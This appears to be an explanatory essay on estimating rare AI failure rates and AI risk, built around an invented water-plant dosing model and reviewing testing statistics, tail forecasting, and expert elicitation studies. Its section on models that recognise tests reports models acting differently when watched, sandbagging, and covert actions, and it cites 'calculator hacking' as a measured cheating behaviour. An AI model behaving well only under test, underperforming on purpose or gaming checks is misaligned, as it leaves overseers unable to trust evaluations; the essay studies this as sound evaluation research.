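To show that error B happens less than once in 10 million recommendations, the plant needs 30 million tests without a failure. At 10,000 recommendations a year, that is 3,000 years of use. One failure raises the requirement to about 47 million tests. The model must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million tests without a failure. It would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285 million to have a 90% chance.

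Rare failures matter more to the supplier than to any one plant. If 1,000 plants use the model, they receive 10 million recommendations a year, and the chance of at least one error B in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 63%

For a single plant, the chance is only 0.1%. Together, the 1,000 plants would accumulate 30 million recommendations in three years, but that is a poor substitute for testing because, if the rate is 1 in 10 million, an average of three cities would have received unsafe water by then.

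### Why the upper limit is a poor estimate

If the plant uses 3/n as a cautious estimate of likelihood in the risk formula, the result can mostly reflect how little the plant has tested. After one year without error B, the plant has 10,000 clean recommendations and an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. The formula then gives an expected loss of 10,000 × 3/10,000 × 100 million dollars, or 300 million dollars a year, which is 3,000 times the earlier figure.

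*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such attempts to be conservative may backfire when analysts use the limits in further calculations. It recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst already knows, and updating it with the test results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several limits. Suppose the plant sees none of five kinds of dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations. The limit for each kind is 3 in 10,000, so adding them gives 15 in 10,000. But the limit for all five kinds together is also only 3 in 10,000, because the plant saw no errors in the whole group.

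Drug regulators have run into a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that companies use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that patients reported later but that never appeared in trials. The assigned frequency can be higher than the true one.

A prior avoids these absurdities if the analyst has good grounds for it, but few systems closely similar to a new language model have long records to base a prior on.

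### The limit for ordinary software

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a computer system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which would take 1,141,550 years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

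One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers seem to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing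 as showing that a single program's failures are. A plant that uses a second language model to check the first has the same problem, and probably a worse one if the two models were trained on much the same text.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit with a prior. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it this chance of running for a further time t:

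t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A period of testing without failure therefore gives only even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. An observer who knows more can be more optimistic, but that optimism rests mostly on what they believed before the test. For example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more hours without failure must essentially have believed from the start that it would run that long. The development method's track record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced an adequately reliable program ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12.

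They don't conclude that such strict requirements are pointless. Even at one failure per billion hours, they put the chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, though its writers accept that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

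Testing time is a smaller obstacle for a language model at a water plant than it was for aircraft computers. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The plant's model makes about one recommendation an hour. If a test takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can complete 30 million tests in three and a half days. Finding 30 million different, realistic situations and judging all the answers is harder. An engineer who spent five minutes on each test would need 2.5 million hours.

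Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, because the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. This is a strong argument against a claim that a model is safe in every use, but a weaker one against a claim about one plant that uses the model only to set chlorine doses, because the plant's operators can at least describe the range of weather, water quality and equipment faults they expect.

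### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one query may produce a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, though both pass a single test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest ones in a small test to forecast the worst that a model will do in a much larger deployment:

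1. Draw test queries from the same source as the future ones and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

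The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values come to follow one of three distributions as the sample grows. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot.

Here is an invented example. In tests at the water plant, one situation in 100 has at least a 1 in 1 million chance of producing a dangerous dose, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when situations become ten times rarer. Under the Gumbel assumption, it keeps shrinking by a third:

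| How rare the situation is | Chance of a dangerous dose per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the line holds over the whole range, the average chance of a dangerous dose is about 1 in 750,000 per recommendation, and more than 90% of that risk comes from situations rarer than 1 in 1,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary situations would include hardly any of those rare situations and would almost certainly find no failure.

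Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made a forecast from a small part of them and compared it with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries and so extrapolates from typical behaviour. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the Gumbel forecasts of the worst query were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten on average (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72%. This matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

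An average error of a factor of 50 is still large enough to move a hazard by one or two bands in a risk matrix where each band spans a factor of ten. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 tests to error B requires a 10,000-fold extrapolation. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling, but a dangerous answer can take many other forms.

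*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways the forecast can fail. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. At the water plant, a thousand situations from a dry year would reveal little about a flood. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, and scored each by the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This counts against relying on the 34% figure outside the original experiments.

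Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large mock deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary training to reduce leaks cut it less than sixfold. In a maze with rare traps, the new method cut the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training.

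A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, and with a fixed split of the tasks, the forecast improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks adjustments that would raise a risk score, and in the password game it also made leaks much rarer. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Their main tasks were artificial, and they tested only on kinds of tasks that had appeared in training. A waterworks could therefore benefit from the idea only if the training included examples of rare situations, such as floods.

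### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how misleading a single answer per query can be. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' training, and had another model judge the answers. They first took each model's single most likely answer, found by always choosing the likeliest next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request:

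| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful. The figures also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with only harmless answers would have a 63% chance of counting as harmful. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's result, unless Llama's refusals are much easier to mistake for harmful answers.

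Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They build an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x and q(x) the probability that the altered copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With k samples from the altered copy, the estimate is:

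estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k samples

Suppose a query has only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 samples and the altered copy gives half the time. Each time the copy gives that answer, it counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000. In 500 samples, the copy gives it about 250 times, so the estimated risk is about 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1/10,000, which matches the original model's risk. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answer.

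The researchers make the altered copy by taking the difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding it to the model's activity as it writes. They choose how much of the difference to add, and how far to blend the copy with the original, so that the estimates vary as little as possible. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

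If that saving carried over to the water plant, it would reduce 30 million tests to between 1.5 and 3 million. It may not carry over, because Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of one query at a time, and the plant's operators don't know which situations to ask about. Small changes in wording can also change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target, and for one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The comparison runs stopped at 10,000 answers, which is enough to check the higher estimate by sampling but far too few to check the lower one. For the rewordings with the highest estimates, ordinary sampling did produce harmful answers sooner.

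The altered copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Altering a model to make it answer forbidden questions won't make it more likely to misread a table of chlorine doses. The method worked for invented facts and flattery, which are closer to ordinary mistakes, but only on 20 leading questions for each. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, so the supplier would probably have to run it for the plant.

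### Checking forecasts against real use

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble those in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to meet this condition by using real conversations with earlier models. They replace the earlier model's last reply with one from the new model and measure how often the new model misbehaves. After the release, they compare this rate with the rate in real use.

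The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. The study forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

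This is better evidence than a laboratory test can provide, because real-world results could prove the forecasts wrong. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than simply guessing that nothing would change, and it beat that guess in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. It was more useful where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, where it beat the guess in 8 of 11 categories.

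The method is also not sensitive enough to detect error B. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, which is what the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without that misbehaviour. Error B is 300 times rarer than that. Their data also exclude business accounts and models that customers build into their own software, which is how a waterworks would probably use one. A plant could replay its own logs, but they would contain only 10,000 recommendations a year. Attackers would also look for whatever the replayed queries left out.

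### Judges and unnamed failures

With millions of answers to check, the tester needs an automatic judge, usually another language model. If the judge misses half of the dangerous recommendations, the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no detected failures doubles to 6/n. The tester could adjust for this if they knew the share missed, but measuring it requires many examples of dangerous recommendations, which the tester lacks. A judge that misreads the dosing table in the same way as the model will also miss all the errors that result.

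A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe recommendations, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests, alongside about three real failures if the failure rate is 1 in 10 million. Counting every flag as a failure would overstate the rate by a factor of about 1,000. People can review 3,000 cases, so using a strict judge followed by human review is workable.

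Neither extrapolation nor importance sampling works for an error that nobody has listed. To find such errors, Williams and colleagues have an automated auditor search the simulated replies for new problems. They tested this on an earlier release and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the launch. The method works for new behaviours that are common enough to appear in the sample and odd enough for the auditor to notice.

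### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests doesn't remove the resulting bias. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the plant's tests and takes special care in all of them. Then only 300,000 of 30 million tests show how it behaves in ordinary use, and a clean record puts the failure rate there below 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. If it recognises every test, the record provides no evidence about ordinary use.

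Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. They measured success by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that the internal activity of all six models it examines also differs between tests and real use.

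A model may recognise a test without acting on it, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions, and in which removing that reasoning could make covert actions more common. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions have no consequences, or may hide an ability by underperforming on purpose. Because these effects can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, a tester can't correct for them by adding a safety margin in one direction.

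According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

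Williams and colleagues found that models recognised realistic simulated conversations as tests much less often than they recognised traditional evaluations, and about as often as they suspected a test in real use. This is reassuring about tests of ordinary chat, but it is weaker evidence about complex work with tools, where convincing simulations are harder to build.

Test recognition matters more for deliberate tampering than for honest mistakes. A model that intends to tamper with the plant has a reason to behave well when watched, but one that misreads a table will probably misread it in a test too, unless it checks its work more carefully there. For mistakes like error B, unrealistic test situations probably distort the measured failure rate more than test recognition does.

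### From a dangerous answer to harm

The example so far assumes that every dangerous recommendation reaches the taps. In a real plant, an operator may reject it or a shut-off valve may stop the water. Littlewood and Strigini make the same distinction between a computer failure and an accident at the plant it controls. They suggest starting with the safety goal for the whole plant and working out from that how reliable the computer has to be.

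This can make the testing problem much smaller. Suppose the model gives a dangerous recommendation once in 100,000 times, the operator misses one in ten of these, and the valve fails to stop one in ten of those the operator misses. Unsafe water then reaches the city once in 10 million recommendations:

1/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

By the rule of three, 300,000 tests without a failure are enough to support the first figure, and 30 trials without a failure are enough to support each of the others. The plant now needs about 300,000 tests instead of 30 million, and it could perhaps design and judge that many properly.

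The multiplication is valid only if the one-in-ten figures hold for the model's actual mistakes. Operators may catch every absurd dose but few plausible ones, and they may be more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night shift. If the model and the valve rely on the same faulty sensor, the result is a common-cause failure like that of the two reactor pumps. Butler and Finelli's warning about redundant programs also applies here. In one of their examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, rather than once in 10 billion as independence would imply, and a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The plant can give the valve its own sensor, but it still needs to test the operator and the valve with the mistakes that the model actually makes.

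## How far can expert estimates fill the gap?

Testing can show how often a model misreads a dosing table, but not how often someone will use AI to attack a waterworks. Analysts usually turn to expert elicitation to estimate that kind of likelihood. They can ask experts for the probability of the outcome directly or, as in probabilistic risk assessment, ask for the probability of each step leading to it, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the answers.

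The words "given that the earlier ones have succeeded" are easy to neglect. In an invented example, an attacker must do three things to poison a city's water: break into the plant's office network, cross from there into the control system, and change the chlorine dose without setting off an alarm. Nine attackers in ten are amateurs with a 5% chance of succeeding at each step. The tenth is a professional with an 80% chance. Averaged over all attackers, the success rate for each step is 12.5%, and multiplying the three averages gives a very different result from the true one:

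- Product of the averages: 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2%, or about 1 attempt in 500
- True chance: 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 5.1%, or about 1 attempt in 20

The first calculation comes out too low because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably a professional. The correct probabilities are 12.5% for the first step, 53% for the second given the first, and 77% for the third given the first two. Dependence between steps can also make the product of the averages too high, for example when a break-in alerts the operators and makes the later steps harder.

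An omitted path always makes the estimate too low. Suppose a contractor's remote connection leads straight into the control system, and another 5% of attempts succeed that way. The true chance is then about 10%, and estimating the three listed steps more carefully would not reveal the missing 5%.

A direct estimate avoids both errors if the expert has considered every path, but nobody else can check this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to compare with test results, but they miss possibilities that a broad judgement might allow for. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the same step, so the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

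### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The study covers 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Severe" covers losses of 100 million to 10 billion dollars, or up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or something the study treats as comparable, such as a global collapse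 of democracy. Experts did this once for a world with no additional AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with safeguards |
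|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to models that can, for example, deceive people, hack computers or help design weapons. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing to release AI before it is safe. The two have the same mean severity, but their chances of catastrophe differ by five percentage points. The mean doesn't show this difference because it averages ordinal ranks like those in a risk matrix, so a chance of "catastrophic" that is a few percentage points lower can be offset by moving a few points from "substantial" to "severe".

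When losses are measured in money, the offset is far too small. Suppose a typical severe loss is 1 billion dollars and a typical catastrophic one is 1 trillion. The expected loss is then about 215 billion dollars for dangerous capabilities and 166 billion for competitive dynamics, and the four lower levels together contribute less than 1 billion to either figure. A ranking by expected loss therefore depends almost entirely on the catastrophe column. Power centralization has a lower mean severity than competitive dynamics but a higher chance of catastrophe, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The intervals in the catastrophe column overlap so much that another sample of experts might have produced a different order.

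The intervals show only how much the average might change with different experts, not how far the experts as a group may be from the truth. The average also hides disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues found was sharpest over the probability of catastrophe. If a quarter of a panel said 70% and the rest said 5%, the average would be about 21%, which is not close to what anyone on the panel believed.

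An expert's estimate also depends on what they counted as a catastrophe. A loss of 100 billion dollars is far more likely than a million deaths, but both qualify. The financial threshold was originally 10 billion dollars, but it was raised because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A harm that costs 10 billion dollars a year adds up to 50 billion in five years without growing, and 50 billion falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" on the final scale. An expert who added up yearly losses could therefore reach 10% while being much less pessimistic than one who imagined a single disaster.

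The categories are too broad to be useful for the water plant. Error B would fall under "lack of capability or robustness", along with every other reliability failure worldwide.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Few people who accept the individual figures would accept a total of 85%, and the figures don't imply it, because the risks overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a biological weapon, the attack would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the developer had released the model too early to beat a rival, the attack could also count under "competitive dynamics". If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely single risk,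 or about 22%. The study's figures are as consistent with 22% as with 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against the 85% reading because they did not ask for the joint probability and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. The joint probability can't be calculated from individual answers either, because experts rated only the risks in their own field, and as few as 34 people had expertise in a given risk. Expected losses also can't be added up across the 24 risks, because the risks overlap and the same biological attack could be counted three times.

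They also describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They treat the 10% line as a reference point, since small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across it. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and may worry most about their own field. A possible sign of this appears in a separate question, in which all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but only twentieth by severity.

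### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, takes the step-by-step approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, two of them aimed at critical infrastructure such as energy and water. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

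The chance of success is itself a product, with one term for each stage the attack requires, such as getting into the network or moving through it. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs 500,000 dollars, for a total of 50 million dollars a year. If AI raises every factor by 50%, the total rises about fivefold, to roughly 253 million dollars. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four factors could be twice or half its estimated value, the estimated total could be up to 16 times too high or too low.

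The team first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks. The answers give a curve that links test results to harm, so analysts can use a new model's score to estimate harm without convening a new panel.

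The elicitation was designed to reduce overconfidence. For every question, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and answered again.

Collecting such estimates takes a lot of expert time. The model of a ransomware attack on a small company needed 50 estimates from each person, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Those nine worked only on that model. For the other eight models, including the two on infrastructure, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible values.

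In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one language model simulated all five, so they can all make the same mistake.

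The human estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. An expert who is far from the group's view has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08. The combined distribution of harm was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the expected (mean) harm, and it became more skewed as the assumed AI became more capable.

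### What the cyber models estimated

In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise it considerably more. For attacks on large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts estimated that the AI of the time could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that AI able to solve every task probably could. The Mythos models have since found exploitable flaws in every major operating system, so the estimates for more capable AI are probably the relevant ones now.

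In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is at least plausible. The simulated experts also gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for a world without AI, and this lowers the mean even if the best guess goes up. The team turned estimates of quantities into distributions with this mean:

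mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Here is an invented example for the number of attacks in a year:

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 10 | 105 | 25 |
| With AI | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

The best guess rises by a fifth, but the mean falls by half because the expert has become more confident. A reader who saw only the means would wrongly conclude that AI had made the world safer.

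The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which has the opposite effect. They measure only economic harm, although an attack on a waterworks could kill people. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models deal only with misuse, such as an attacker poisoning the water, so they don't cover the honest mistake behind error B.

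### Bayesian networks

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows into it come from the quantities it depends on. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of those quantities' values.

An analyst can use a network to correct the mistake in the waterworks example by adding a node for the attacker's skill, with an arrow to each of the three steps. The estimated chance that the attack will succeed is then 5.1% instead of 0.2%. The analyst can also update the estimates with new evidence. If the operators discover that somebody has broken into the office network, the chance that the attacker is a professional rises from 10% to 64%, and the chance that the attack will succeed rises from 5.1% to 41%.

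Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, see two main advantages in the method. It makes the dependence between stages explicit, whereas some simpler cyber-risk models treat the factors as nearly independent, and it can incorporate new evidence from benchmarks, simulated attacks and real incidents. They compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal to use Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds.

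The drawback is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 of them. SaferAI reduces the number by asking for the chance that each stage succeeds given only the previous stage and the AI's test score. That is enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, because an attack ends if any stage fails. But the resulting network can't answer many other questions, such as how success at one stage changes the odds at another. It also depends on experts giving conditional answers. If they think of the average attacker at every stage, the product is wrong in the same way as before, even if the diagram is well drawn. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

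### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A network includes the contractor's remote connection only if somebody thinks of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central weakness of current AI risk analysis. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. When SaferAI selected scenarios, for example, it favoured attacks that were already common and removed those that seemed unrealistic. This is sensible when data are scarce, but it leaves out most of what has never happened.

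Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work between two groups. One writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including what caused them and what might have limited the damage. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process repeats. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the two groups should be independent of each other. One reason to agree is that people who have spent weeks on a story may overestimate its likelihood.

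The proposal is modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. In one case, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. This precedent supports only half of the proposal, because the programme asks insurers to estimate the losses and not the probability of the attack. An insurer can look up which of its customers are downwind, but it has no comparable record for estimating how likely the bomb is.

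Detail makes the second task harder. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriter has to decide which wider set of attacks the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or any in an American city. This is the reference-class problem again, with no past cases to count. Detail still helps in estimating losses and finding safeguards, since a story about the contractor's connection would show the plant's operators what to disconnect.

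The evidence for the proposal is a mathematical model in which, under certain assumptions about costs, combining speculation with underwriting gives better risk estimates than relying on past events alone. In the model, imagining more events helps if underwriters can judge them reasonably well. The model doesn't establish whether human underwriters can do this for AI.

### Are imperfect numbers better than none?

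The best argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that other people can dispute them. If one expert estimates that AI doubles the number of attackers and another estimates that it makes no difference, they can see what they disagree about, which they might not notice if both wrote "moderate". In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that a number can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will raise the damage from some crime tenfold and the damage doesn't change, its authors have to explain why.

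They also tested how well a reviewer can catch errors. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with the reasons for each, after falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three planted errors. It shows that an expert can spot a number that contradicts what he knows, which is less helpful where little is known.

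The usual objection to expert estimates is false precision, and the Delphi study is an example. A footnote in the paper explains that the percentages are beliefs, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for a wider audience, states as its first finding that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. It adds that most established frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable, and so relies heavily on a threshold that the paper calls descriptive. The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary had the same problem. The footnotes are accurate in both cases, but most readers see only the summary.

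The method of averaging expert estimates can determine whether a plant should buy a safeguard. Suppose three experts put the chance of error B at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, for an expected loss of 370,000 dollars a year. The middle estimate is 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year. A safeguard that costs 200,000 dollars a year is therefore worth buying if the plant uses the ordinary average, but not if it uses the middle estimate. The ordinary average treats each expert as equally likely to be right, and both the Delphi study and SaferAI weight their experts equally. But the most worried expert's estimate largely determines the ordinary average, which is appropriate if that expert knows something the others don't, but not if the expert is merely anxious.

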